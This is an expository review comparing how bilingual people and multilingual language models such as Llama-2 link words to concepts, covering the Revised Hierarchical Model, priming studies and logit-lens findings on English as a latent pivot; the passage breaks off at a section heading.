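# Shared concepts across languages in multilingual language models and in bilingual people

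## How bilingual word processing and language models are studied

Multilingual language models are programs that read and write text in many languages. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked whether a person who speaks two languages has one store of meanings for both or a separate store for each, and computer scientists now ask much the same about the models. The two fields' instruments differ, but both use single-word translation as a task. A French–Chinese bilingual who reads "fleur" can answer with 花 ("flower"). Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, can do the same. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave it four French words, each followed by its Chinese translation, and then "fleur" without a translation, and the model supplied 花.

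A translation alone does not show how a person or model produced it. To get from the French word for "flower" to the Chinese one, they might use a concept of a flower that belongs to neither language, go through a word in a third language, or recall a memorised pair.

### Word forms, concepts and Weinreich's three types

Psychologists call a person's store of words the mental lexicon, and they separate a word's form (its sound and spelling) from its meaning. De Groot and Barry (1992), in *The Multilingual Community*, think a division like this is almost unavoidable, since a reader has to recognise a string of letters before understanding it. In this literature, a concept is a meaning that different languages express with different words. Researchers write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words. For example, "flower", "fleur" and 花 are three forms for the concept FLOWER. L1 is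 a person's first language and L2 is a language learned later. A speaker's dominant language is the one they know best, which may not be their L1, and a model's is the one that makes up most of its training text.

Later work often returns to a classification from the linguist Uriel Weinreich's 1953 book *Languages in Contact*. In coordinate bilingualism, a word and its translation have separate concepts, while in compound bilingualism they share one. In subordinate bilingualism, the second-language (L2) word connects to its first-language (L1) translation and has no direct link to the concept. Weinreich associated the subordinate type with learners, but allowed that some fluent speakers still interpret every L2 word through L1.

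De Groot and Barry point out that the types in this scheme describe words as well as people, and that one person's lexicon may contain all three. Many later studies ignored this. An experiment that averages over fifty words may therefore average over different arrangements. The languages themselves also limit which arrangements are possible. *“Compound” and “Coordinate” Bilingualism: A Conceptual Artifact* (1970) gives the example of demonstratives. Standard English has "this", "that", "these" and "those", while northeast Scots uses "this", "that" and "yon" for both singular and plural, so a speaker of both cannot merge the two sets into one compound system.

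Psychologists now usually discuss routes from a word to its meaning instead of types. In word association, an L2 word is linked to its meaning through its L1 translation, as in Weinreich's subordinate type. In concept mediation, the L2 word is linked directly to the concept.

### What reaction times can and cannot show

Most of the evidence about people consists of response times, measured in milliseconds. The reasoning behind using them goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders, who compared a simple reaction with one that also required a choice and treated the extra time as the time taken to choose (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015, *Donders is dead*).

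*Lexical and conceptual representation in beginning and proficient bilinguals* (Potter, So, Von Eckardt and colleagues, 1984) tested the two routes by comparing how long people take to translate a word into L2 with how long they take to name a picture in L2. Under word association, people translate directly from the L1 word to the L2 word, but to name a picture they must go from the picture to the concept, then to the L1 word, then to the L2 word. Translation should therefore be clearly faster. Under concept mediation, both tasks go through the concept and then directly to the L2 word, so they should take about the same time.

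Reaction times are hard to interpret because each one is the total duration of several processing steps. *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram* used brain recordings from 26 people to divide the response time in one decision task into five steps: early visual processing, late visual processing, orientation of attention, the decision, and execution of the response. A difference in reaction time between two conditions could arise in any of these steps. Subtracting one task's reaction time from another's isolates a step only if the tasks differ in that step alone.

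Semantic priming is the other main technique. In a lexical decision task, participants judge whether a string of letters is a word, and they answer faster when a related word (the prime) comes just before it. The usual explanation is that reading the prime activates its concept, and this activation spreads to neighbouring concepts. If a prime from the other language speeds up the answer as much as a prime from the same language does, the two languages presumably connect to the same concepts.

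Unfortunately there are other ways to get the same speed-up. Participants may guess what is coming, or may compare the two meanings after reading both words. De Groot and Barry describe two studies from the same journal issue that tried to exclude these processes and reached opposite conclusions:

- Tzelgov and Eben-Ezra tested Hebrew–English bilinguals and presented most targets in the language of the prime, so that participants would not expect the other language. Cross-language priming appeared anyway, even when the target followed quickly, and also when participants simply read the words aloud. They concluded that translations share a concept.
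- Keatley and de Gelder tested Dutch–French bilinguals with 200 milliseconds between the start of the prime and the start of the target. When participants had to answer before a deadline, cross-language priming vanished and priming within one language survived. They concluded that the meanings are separate, though they softened this because a word still primed its own translation under the deadline.

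De Groot and Barry suggest that both may be right, for different people or different words. The choice of task matters too. Menenti (2006), in *L2-L1 word association in bilinguals*, tested German speakers who knew Dutch well on pairs of Dutch words such as "grap" (joke) and "fiets" (bicycle). The German for "joke" is "Witz", which rhymes with "fiets", so a reader who silently activates "Witz" should respond faster to "fiets". Menenti found this effect when participants made lexical decisions but not when they made decisions about meaning.

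Even a clear priming result may be consistent with more than one model of the bilingual lexicon. In *Models of Bilingual Representation and Processing*, Kroll and Tokowicz discuss a 1984 experiment by Kirsner and colleagues that ruled out three of five possible models. Of the remaining two, one linked words directly to translations and related words in the other language, and the other kept the two languages' words separate but connected them to a shared layer of concepts. Kroll and Tokowicz also distinguish storage from access, which early studies had conflated. A person might have one shared store but access only one language at a time, or have two separate stores that are always both active.

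Pavlenko (2009) argues in *Conceptual Representation in the Bilingual Lexicon and Second Language Vocabulary Learning* that reaction times measure how strongly two words are connected, not how much meaning they share. A strong connection may come from practice or from similar form. De Groot and Nas found in 1991 that English–Dutch cognates, which are similar in form and meaning (such as "rose" and "roos"), primed each other, while "bird" and "vogel" did not. They inferred that only the cognates share a concept. Pavlenko replies that the same participants might well have called exactly the same animals "bird" and "vogel" if shown a set of pictures. Some studies have also found priming between false friends, which are similar in form but different in meaning (Dutch "room" means cream). This is consistent with similar form causing the priming. Pavlenko's objection seems right, so timing data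 are much more direct evidence about the routes between words and concepts than about what the concepts contain.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. At each step the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. For their test, Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could read the probabilities of, for example, 花 and "flower" directly from the output.

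For each position in the text the model holds a list of numbers, the hidden state. In the smallest Llama-2 this list has 4,096 entries and in the largest 8,192. It starts as a fixed list for the token at that position and then passes through a series of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states at this position and all earlier ones, and adds it to what is already there:

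$$h^{(j)} = h^{(j-1)} + f_j$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ is the hidden state after layer $j$ and $f_j$ is that layer's update. The hidden state is thus a running sum, and what one layer adds stays in place unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, $m$, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $U$, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = U h^{(m)}$$

The result is a score, or logit, $z_t$ for every token $t$. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

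$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Only differences between logits matter. If 花 scores 2 points above "flower", it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. (The formulas leave out some rescaling of the hidden state along the way.)

This arithmetic has no part set aside for concepts, and it doesn't label hidden states as French or Chinese. If a model does separate meaning from form, the separation arose in training, and researchers have to look for it.

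### Four tools for examining hidden states

The hidden state has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to a middle layer, as if it were the last, and see which token ranks highest. This method is called the logit lens. On the "fleur" prompt, the English "flower" ranks highest in the middle layers of Llama-2, and 花 ranks highest in the final layers. A model's latent language is the language that a probe of this kind detects in its middle layers. The lens only observes the hidden state, and it misses any part that lies at right angles to the rows of $U$, because that part adds nothing to the logits. Later layers may still use that part. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens fails to produce plausible tokens on some models, including the multilingual model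 BLOOM.

In activation patching, an intervention method, a researcher runs the "fleur" prompt and saves the hidden state at the last position after, say, layer 40. The researcher then runs the same prompt with "neige" (snow), whose correct answer is 雪, replaces the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the output changes to 花, the saved state contained enough information to specify FLOWER. If it stays 雪, either the saved state did not yet contain that information or the later layers used information from "neige" at another position. With prompts that differ in both language and concept, the same procedure can test whether patching changes the output's concept without changing its language, or the reverse.

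Researchers can describe a hidden state in finer detail by training a second network to rewrite it as a sparse sum, which uses only a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions respond to one recognisable thing, and a direction that does so is called a feature. A feature that responds to smallness in English, French and Chinese text may represent the concept SMALL. Researchers can observe which features are active, or intervene by adding a feature to the hidden state or subtracting it.

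An attribution graph maps how a model's features influence one another as it produces one output token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this kind of analysis for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, in which features for Texas linked the city to the answer, "Austin". The graph is a hypothesis, which Anthropic's researchers tested by replacing the Texas features with California ones. The model then answered "Sacramento". The researchers acknowledge that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

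Researchers can replace the concept FLOWER with SNOW inside a language model halfway through a translation. Psychologists can change what a person reads or hears, but they cannot make this kind of swap. Evidence from models can therefore be much more direct about the causal steps between a word and its translation.

### Three views, each about people and about models

One view is that words in one language connect to their meanings through words in another. A rival view is that concepts belong to no particular language and words in every language connect to them directly. An intermediate view is that a word and its translation share part of their meaning, and the rest is specific to each language.

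Three accounts of how languages connect to concepts have been applied to both people and models. The first is that one language works through another. In people this is called word association, which the Revised Hierarchical Model attributes to second-language beginners; in models, it is the claim that processing runs through a pivot language, usually English. The second is that concepts are separate from language. This corresponds to concept mediation in people and, in models, to a region of the hidden states where the same concept has similar representations whatever the language of the text. The third is that languages share concepts only partly. For people, *The Mental Lexicon Features of the Hakka-Mandarin Dialect Bilingual* cites the Sense Model, in which a word and its translation share some senses but not others. For models, Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in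 Neural Translation*, splits a word's hidden state in a translation model into a part for the concept, a shift for the language and a remainder specific to that word in that language.

The list omits complete separation because Kirsner and colleagues rejected it, reasoning that a person whose lexicon had no links between the languages could not translate.

None of the three views explains how a speaker or model produces a word in the right language. In people, many psychologists attribute this to inhibitory control, the suppression of one language in order to speak the other. Models sometimes answer in a language the user did not ask for, an error known as language confusion.

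### Why compare people with models

Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, so it is not very surprising that their output resembles human output. Whether they produce it in a human-like way is a separate question. Word translation is useful for studying it because 花 is the right answer under all three views, which differ only about what happens between the original word and its translation.

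Participants in the wider dispute often use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of language models as evidence about human language, discusses the objection that showing two systems solve the same problem does not justify conclusions about the steps they use. One critic, Resnik, imagines alien-built boxes that behave as people do, and asks why anyone would expect the boxes' mechanisms to correspond to ours. The reply accepts that this thought experiment describes the present situation well.

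*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) re-examined Centaur, a language model adapted to predict human choices in psychology experiments. General-purpose models with fairly simple prompts and retrieval fitted the human data about as well as Centaur did, and several other models closely resembled human brain activity without being trained to predict human choices. If quite different systems all pass the same behavioural test, passing it is weak evidence about how any of them works.

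Interpretability tools can help with this problem because they examine the steps themselves. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends them for this purpose but says the main difficulty is that layers and activation patterns do not map cleanly onto psychological constructs. A concept in a model is a pattern in a list of numbers, whereas psychologists infer a person's concepts from errors, timing or brain recordings. Any claim that the two match depends on an assumption about which measurement in the model corresponds to which in the person.

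## The view that a second language reaches meaning through the first

In the word-association route, a reader gets from a second-language (L2) word to its meaning through the first-language (L1) translation. An English speaker learning French, for example, would read "fleur", think of "flower", and get the meaning from the English word. This seems plausible because such learners usually learn "fleur" from a list that pairs it with "flower". The evidence is now mostly against this route for fluent speakers reading in L2, but psychologists still disagree about beginners and about translation from L2 into L1.

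### Translating words and naming pictures

Besides translating into L2 and naming pictures in L2, Potter and colleagues' participants read words aloud and named pictures in L1. These extra tasks make it possible to say how large a gap word association predicts. Let $r$ be the time to recognise a printed word, $p$ the time to get from a picture to its concept, $b_1$ the time to get from the concept to the L1 word, $t$ the time to get from the L1 word to the L2 word, and $s$ the time to say the answer. Under word association the two tasks take

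$$\text{translating: } r + t + s \qquad\qquad \text{naming the picture: } p + b_1 + t + s$$

so naming the picture takes longer by $p + b_1 - r$. Everything to do with L2 has cancelled out. The gap should therefore be the same size as the gap between naming a picture in L1 ($p + b_1 + s$) and reading an L1 word aloud ($r + s$). Adults typically need a couple of hundred milliseconds more to name a picture than to read its name, so the hypothesis predicts a large difference.

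Under concept mediation, the printed L1 word leads to its concept (taking time $m_1$), and the concept leads to the L2 word (taking time $b_2$):

$$\text{translating: } r + m_1 + b_2 + s \qquad\qquad \text{naming the picture: } p + b_2 + s$$

The gap is now $p - (r + m_1)$, the difference between the time it takes to get from a picture to the concept and from a word to the concept. One group of participants sorted pictures and words into categories, which requires the meaning but not the name. Their sorting times give a separate estimate of this difference, which is usually small.

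Potter and colleagues ran the comparison on proficient Chinese–English bilinguals and on American high school students who were not fluent in French. Both groups' results fitted concept mediation and contradicted the predictions of word association. The students' results are more surprising because these students resemble the learners Weinreich had in mind when he described subordinate bilingualism. But they had already studied some French, and later experiments with people at an earlier stage of learning did find the word-association pattern.

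The comparison is also limited because both critical tasks end with an L2 word and neither begins with one. The result is good evidence that people go through the concept when they produce an L2 word, but much weaker evidence about how they get from an L2 word to its meaning when they read it. Word association could still be the right account of reading even if it is wrong about production.

### The Revised Hierarchical Model

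Kroll and Stewart proposed in 1994 that a second language reaches meaning through the first. Their Revised Hierarchical Model (RHM) describes people who learned a second language after early childhood. In the model, these people have a store of first-language words, a smaller store of second-language words, and one store of concepts that both languages share. All three stores are connected, but the strength of the connections differs because of the order in which the person learned the two languages.

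| Link | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| L1 word to and from concept | Strong | The speaker used L1 for years before starting L2 |
| L2 word to L1 word | Strong | The learner first understood the L2 word by way of its translation |
| L1 word to L2 word | Weak | The learner had less need to go from the familiar word to the new one |
| L2 word to and from concept | Weak, but grows with practice | The L1 word already supplied the meaning |

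On this view, an English speaker translating "fleur" into "flower" (backward translation) uses the direct link between the words, because that link is strong and the link from "fleur" to the concept FLOWER is weak. When translating "flower" into "fleur" (forward translation), the same speaker goes through the concept, because "flower" activates FLOWER at once and the direct link to "fleur" is weak. The speaker then has to find "fleur" over another weak link, from the concept to the word. Backward translation should therefore be faster and, unlike forward translation, should not depend on how easy the concept is to process.

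The prediction about speed is not a very good test. Suppose that people translate through the concept in both directions, and let $m_2$ be the time to get from an L2 word to its concept. Then forward translation takes longer than backward translation by

$$(b_2 - b_1) - (m_2 - m_1)$$

The first bracket is the extra time it takes to produce a word in L2 rather than L1, and the second is the extra time it takes to understand one. Most people who have learned a language find it harder to think of a foreign word than to recognise it. If the first bracket is therefore larger than the second, backward translation would be faster even with no direct link between the words. Only the prediction about meaning distinguishes the RHM from plain concept mediation, and most of the later argument is about that prediction.

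### Lists grouped by category

Kroll and Stewart tested the effect of meaning with lists of items that either all came from one category, such as fruit, or were in random order. In their first experiment, people named pictures more slowly when the list was grouped. They proposed that a picture of an apple activates APPLE and, to some extent, PEAR and PLUM. When every item is a fruit, this activation builds up, and more words compete to be the answer. In the second experiment, participants alternated between naming pictures and reading words aloud, and grouping no longer slowed their naming.

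The third experiment applied the same method to translation. Dutch speakers fluent in English translated grouped and random lists in both directions. They were slower translating from Dutch into English than from English into Dutch. Grouping the list slowed translation into English further but made no reliable difference to translation into Dutch. The RHM predicts this pattern.

In the first experiment, grouping slowed people down when they named pictures in their first language. This counts against the idea that grouping causes trouble only when the answer is in L2, where speakers know the words less well. The slowdown seems to depend on whether the speaker uses the concept to find the answer.

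Sholl, Sankaranarayanan and Kroll (1995), in *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*, reached the same conclusion by another method. English–Spanish bilinguals named pictures and then translated words, some of which stood for things they had just named. Naming the picture helped them translate the word from L1 into L2, but not from L2 into L1. If naming a picture of a flower makes the concept FLOWER easier to activate for a while, then only translation from L1 into L2 appears to use the concept.

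Both experiments rely on finding no effect in backward translation, which is weaker evidence than finding one. Backward translation is also the quicker task, so it has less room to speed up. The Dutch participants were fluent, and according to the RHM the link between L2 words and concepts grows with practice, so concepts should already have had some influence on their backward translation. Although a complete absence of interference fits the model's diagram well, it is rather hard to reconcile with the model's account of learning.

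### Effects of meaning in both directions

Other researchers soon found effects that the RHM rules out. De Groot, Dannenburg and Van Hell reported in 1994 that properties of a word's meaning, such as how easily people can imagine the thing it names, predicted translation times in both directions, though somewhat more strongly in the forward direction. La Heij and colleagues reported in 1996 that when people saw a picture alongside the word they were translating, the picture's meaning influenced translation in both directions. A picture has no spelling and belongs to no language, so it is hard to see how it could affect a direct link between two words.

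In 2004, Duyck and Brysbaert had Dutch–French bilinguals translate number words. People tend to respond more slowly to large numbers than to small ones, and psychologists take this as a sign that they are thinking of the quantity. The bilinguals took longer to translate the words for eight than the words for two. This happened in both directions, whether people were much better at one language or about equally good at both. The result is strong evidence that some L2 words reach their meanings directly. It is weaker evidence about L2 nouns in general, because number words form a small set with a fixed order and everyone practises them constantly.

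In *Sentence context modulates visual word recognition and translation in bilinguals*, Van Hell and De Groot (2008) had Dutch–English bilinguals translate ordinary concrete and abstract words, either alone or after a sentence. Concreteness affected translation in both directions when the word stood alone or followed a sentence that fitted it without making it predictable. When the sentence made the word predictable, the effect shrank sharply in both directions. Concreteness is not a pure measure of meaning, because abstract words more often have several possible translations and choosing between them takes time, although a person who chooses by meaning is already using the concept.

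These results rule out the claim that meaning has no influence on backward translation, but not the milder claim that it has less influence than on forward translation. Suppose a speaker goes through the concept on only a fraction $q$ of backward translations and uses the direct link for the rest. An effect of meaning that adds 100 milliseconds whenever the speaker goes through the concept will then add $100q$ milliseconds on average. An experiment of ordinary size would probably miss this effect if $q$ were 0.1 and detect it if $q$ were 0.7. The milder claim would therefore reconcile the studies, and it agrees with the somewhat weaker backward effects in De Groot and colleagues' data. But the RHM gives no value for $q$ for any group of people or kind of word, so the milder claim is compatible with nearly every result in this literature.

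### The 2010 exchange

Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) argued in *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model* that psychologists should give up the RHM, which had been the standard account for fifteen years. Four of the model's defenders, two of whom had helped develop the evidence for it, replied in the same journal. Brysbaert and Duyck made five objections.

Their first objection was that there is little evidence for separate word stores. When people read in one language, similarly spelled words from the other affect how quickly they recognise a word, as one would expect if all the words were in one store. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because two stores that are always both active would produce the same interference, as Kroll and Tokowicz's distinction between storage and access implies. The RHM's predictions about translation also don't require separate stores.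 They depend on the strengths of the links, which could be the same if "fleur" and "flower" were in a single store.

They next objected to selective access, the idea that a bilingual can look up words in one language while the other stays inactive. Many studies of parallel activation contradict this idea. In *The Revised Hierarchical Model*, Kroll, Van Hell and colleagues (2010) accepted that new findings required revisions to the model. The model can also drop selective access without losing its central claim, because if L2 words activate their L1 translations, L1 is not switched off.

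A more fundamental objection to direct links between translations is that they would slow down reading, even though they would help with translating. In the computer models that Brysbaert and Duyck prefer, active words suppress one another until one wins, which is when the reader recognises it. Suppose a Dutch speaker reads the English word "bird". A strong link to its translation, "vogel", would activate a competitor that suppresses "bird" and delays its recognition. The return link, from "vogel" to "bird", is weak in the RHM, so it does little to compensate.

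Priming experiments provide similar evidence. Several research groups have found that an L1 word reliably speeds up decisions about its L2 translation, while the evidence for the reverse is much less consistent. If the strongest link between words runs from L2 to L1, one would expect the opposite. A defender of the RHM could reasonably answer that this sort of priming works through meaning, and that L1 words activate their meanings more strongly. But then the strong link between words has no visible effect in a task where it should have one.

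Kroll and colleagues mainly replied that the critics had judged the model by the wrong kind of evidence. They wrote that "the RHM is fundamentally a model of word production". It was meant to explain how learners connect new words to meanings and how a person's history with two languages affects them later. They argued that a model of how people recognise printed words cannot explain these things by itself.

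Brysbaert and Duyck also objected that L2 words have stronger links to their meanings than the RHM allows. Besides the translation of number words, they could point to experiments in which the meaning of an L2 word influenced people who had no need to think about it. In one, from 2008, bilinguals looked at L2 words and said "animal" or "occupation" depending only on whether the word was in capital or small letters. They were quicker when the word's meaning matched what they had to say. They seem unlikely to have translated the word first, since its meaning was irrelevant to the task. The appeal to learning history helps the RHM somewhat here, because it allows strong links in experienced speakers. But then the evidence for the route through L1 has to come from beginners, and Kroll and Stewart's best-known result came from fluent speakers.

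The last objection was that some parts of a word's meaning are common to both languages and others are specific to one. The RHM cannot represent this distinction because it has a single undivided store of concepts. Brysbaert and Duyck advised researchers to stop repairing the model and instead add a second language to computer models of reading in one language, as the Bilingual Interactive Activation model had done.

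In a counter-reply, Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010), in *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, asked whether they were the only ones to have mistaken the RHM for a model of reading. They collected the articles that had cited it between 1994 and 2009, and set aside those by anyone involved in the dispute, those without experiments, and 56 that they could not obtain. Of the 166 that remained, 83 were about perception and 82 about production. If the RHM applies only to production, half of the researchers who used it had been misled. They then sorted the articles by the part of the model they addressed and what they concluded:

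| Part of the model | Articles | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 processing are asymmetric | 64 | 29 | 25 |
| Processing changes as L2 improves | 30 | 19 | 1 |
| Both languages share one store of concepts | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Access is limited to one language | 6 | 2 | 3 |

(Most of the remaining articles only mentioned the feature.)

Counting articles is a crude method because it gives a study of 12 people the same weight as one of 200, and it does not show whether the supporting studies tested weaker speakers than the others. Still, 29 articles found the asymmetry and 25 found evidence against it, which would be odd if the asymmetry were either absent or general. Most likely it depends on the people, the words or the task, as De Groot and Barry had suggested about priming.

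The best-supported parts of the RHM are also its least distinctive. Its shared store of concepts, for example, is also part of Potter and colleagues' concept mediation. The RHM added the asymmetry, on which the results are almost evenly divided. Brysbaert and colleagues, who began their own research with the model as their guide, wrote that it mainly gave them hypotheses they had to reject, at least for the bilinguals they studied. They also recalled that students nodded in agreement whenever they taught the model.

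They did not accept the model as a secure account of production either, and again expected more progress from extending computer models of speakers of one language. Their preference seems methodologically right. The RHM's diagram labels links only as "strong" or "weak", while a program must give each link a numerical strength and produces response times that can be wrong by a measurable amount.

### A replication with German speakers

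Researchers still use the RHM, and some find what it predicts. Sperl, Schroeger and colleagues (2024), in *Mental representation of words and concepts in late multilingualism*, repeated Kroll and Stewart's design with native German speakers who had advanced English. They added abstract words, which matter because a learner cannot attach them to a picture or an object. They also added picture naming in L2, the task that Potter and colleagues had used, and measured how the lists affected participants' memory for the words. The results largely confirmed the model's predictions about how fast people translate in each direction and which route they prefer.

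In a second experiment, Sperl and colleagues tested people for whom German was not a native language either. The results suggested that the RHM also applies between two languages that a person learned later. This fits poorly with the RHM's explanation for the strengths of the links, which is that the speaker had a full set of L1 words, already tied to concepts, before meeting the first L2 word. If the same pattern appears between two later languages, having learned one of them in infancy cannot be essential. The better-known language, or the one used in the surroundings, might play the same part as L1. Sperl and colleagues suggest that the language of the experiment and of the environment may have influenced the results.

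*Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation* (2026), a brain-imaging study of Japanese learners of English, adopts the RHM while acknowledging the inconsistent results on asymmetry. Its stated reason is that the alternatives, models descended from Bilingual Interactive Activation, assume that both languages use the same script, which Japanese and English do not.

### What the model would have to predict about a language model

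The obvious way to apply the RHM to Llama-2 is to treat English as its L1 and every other language as an L2. The English "flower" that the logit lens shows while the model translates "fleur" into 花 then looks like word association. But the RHM is about words, and a high score for "flower" might instead reflect the concept FLOWER, if the model represents that concept in a way that resembles the English word.

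Words that share an English translation could help to separate these possibilities. English uses "key" for both piano keys and door keys, while German has "Taste" and "Schlüssel", and French has "touche" and "clé". If a model translated from German into French through the English word alone, both German words would lead to "key", and the model would lose the information it needs to choose the right French word. It should then confuse "touche" with "clé" far more often than it confuses French words whose English translations differ. If it rarely confuses them, something other than the English word is carrying the meaning.

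The RHM also predicts an asymmetry between the two directions of translation, unlike the general claim that English comes in the middle. Language models have no reaction times to compare, since every token passes through the same number of layers, but researchers can alter the concept directly. If they replace the features for FLOWER with those for SNOW partway through a translation from English into French, the output should change. From French into English, on a strict reading of the RHM, the output should still be "flower", because that route does not use the concept. Researchers could also adapt Kroll and Stewart's experiment by giving the model example translations drawn either from one category or from several. Grouped examples slow people down but might well help a model by narrowing down the likely answers. In either case, grouping should, according to the RHM, make a difference from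 English into French and little or none from French into English.

The RHM would have to treat translation between two languages other than English, such as from "fleur" to 花, as a backward translation into English followed by a forward translation out of it. The English word should therefore appear first, then the concept, then the Chinese word. This prediction would fail if features for FLOWER were already active and influencing the answer before any trace of the English word appeared.

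It is still unclear why a language model would have this asymmetry. The RHM attributes the asymmetry in people to learning one language before the other, but developers usually train a multilingual model on text in many languages mixed together. The training text contains far more English than French, but the model does not learn a complete English vocabulary before attaching French words to it. Researchers could test whether the order of learning matters by training two models on the same text, one with all the English first and the other with the languages mixed throughout. If the RHM's explanation also applies to language models, the model that learned English first should depend more on English words when it translates from French.

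## The view that language models work through English

A model that knows English much better than Estonian could handle an Estonian question by translating it into English, answering it there and translating the answer back. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) had models translate their own prompts into English first, which consistently beat answering directly on five tasks. Some models that can use tools translate into English without being told to. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that removing the translation tool made three of four models, those that relied on it heavily, behave less consistently across languages, but only once the researchers had matched the runs for length.

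The pivot view is that a language model works through English in the layers between the prompt and the first token of the answer. In the popular version, the model thinks in English and translates into the language of the answer, such as Estonian, at the last moment. Wendler and colleagues appear to have been the first to test this on hidden states, and their answer was a qualified yes.

### Which language ranks first at each layer

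Llama-2 was a natural choice because English made up 89.70% of its two trillion training tokens, while German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. The Chinese share still came to 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the model to do simple tasks in Chinese.

Besides translation prompts such as "fleur" to 花, Wendler and colleagues used repetition and cloze prompts. A repetition prompt gives four Chinese words twice each and a fifth once, and the model has to repeat the fifth. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples and then a sentence with a gap, such as one about something people often give as a gift and can find in gardens. The cloze task is especially useful for testing the pivot view because the prompt does not contain the word for "flower" in any language, so if English appears, the model is not simply translating a word it has just read.

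The researchers also needed answers whose language was unmistakable. The token "an", for instance, is common in English, French and German. Chinese was the cleanest case, since every word on their list was a single token. In the other languages they dropped any word that begins with the same token as its English translation, as French "photographier" does, which left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these words consist of several tokens, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right answer $w_\ell$ in language $\ell$:

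$$P(\ell) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t)$$

They then applied the logit lens after every layer, at the last position of the prompt. In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese answer nor its English version had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English version rose sharply around the middle and then declined, while that of the Chinese answer grew slowly, then jumped in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama-2 showed this pattern, as did Mistral-7B, a model from a different family. The pattern also held for German, French and Russian answers.

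When the model only had to repeat a word, not translate it, the English version still came first in most languages, though less markedly. In Chinese, the probabilities of the two versions rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may explain this difference, since all of the Chinese words had their own token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If so, English comes first partly because of how the vocabulary divides up words, and not only because of how the model represents their meanings.

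### Three phases in the largest model

To find out how much of a hidden state the logit lens can pick up, Wendler and colleagues defined a quantity called token energy. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding's row for token $t$, and let $v$ be the number of tokens (32,000). The token energy $E$ of a hidden state $h$ is given by

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

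The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the rows, so it is small if the hidden state is nearly at right angles to most of them. The denominator is the average squared cosine among the rows themselves. A hidden state that aligned with the rows as closely as a typical row does would have an energy of 100%. Because the formula gives $E^2$, an energy of 20% means that the hidden state's average squared cosine with the rows is 4% of the average among the rows.

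For the model with 80 layers, translating into Chinese, they found three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the next-token probabilities | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens are equally likely and 1 bit if two tokens each have a probability of one half. So the lens shows almost nothing in the first phase and a confident prediction, usually in English, in the second.

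The prediction can be very confident in the second phase, even though the hidden state barely lines up with any token, because the model rescales the hidden state to a length of about 90 before unembedding it. Each token's row in the unembedding matrix has a length of about 1.5, so the token's logit is roughly 137 times the cosine between its row and the hidden state. Suppose that the cosine is 0.1 for "flower" and zero for every other token. Then the logit for "flower" is almost 14 points higher than each of the others, which gives it a probability of over 95%. Yet only 1% of the hidden state's squared length lies along the row for "flower", so the other 99% can hold something else.

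Wendler and colleagues interpret the phases as follows. In the first, the model combines tokens into words and larger units. In the second, the hidden state is in a "concept space", near the tokens that could express the concept in any language. English tokens are nearest because the model saw so much English in training. The hidden state also contains information about the context and the language of the answer, so its token energy is still low. In the third phase, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information that is no longer needed, so the energy rises. The researchers say they have only a limited understanding of how the concept space is structured.

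### A pivot in meaning

They conclude that the model works internally in concepts rather than in English, and that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. English is therefore a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". Later papers often describe the finding more strongly. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, summarises this line of research as suggesting that models translate into English internally, reason, and then translate back.

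If Llama-2 literally translated "fleur" into English first, it would have the word "flower" around layer 50, and the later layers would have to work from that word alone. On Wendler and colleagues' account, the hidden state at layer 50 instead represents the concept FLOWER along with much other information, and "flower" is just the token closest to that state.

Token energy is the best evidence for the second account. The energy jumps when the model settles on a Chinese word. If the model had settled on an English word in the same way, the energy should have jumped similarly around layer 41, but it stayed flat until layer 70. This is fairly strong evidence against a complete translation into English output tokens. The model could still represent English words in some other form, since token energy only compares hidden states with the unembedding.

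English may also rank first simply because Llama-2's training text contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese. Suppose a middle layer has identified the concept FLOWER, but the model has not yet used the information about which language to answer in. The most likely next token is then "flower", because the concept nearly always appeared in that form in training. A concept that belonged to no language could therefore look English through the logit lens.

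### Facts and ordinary text

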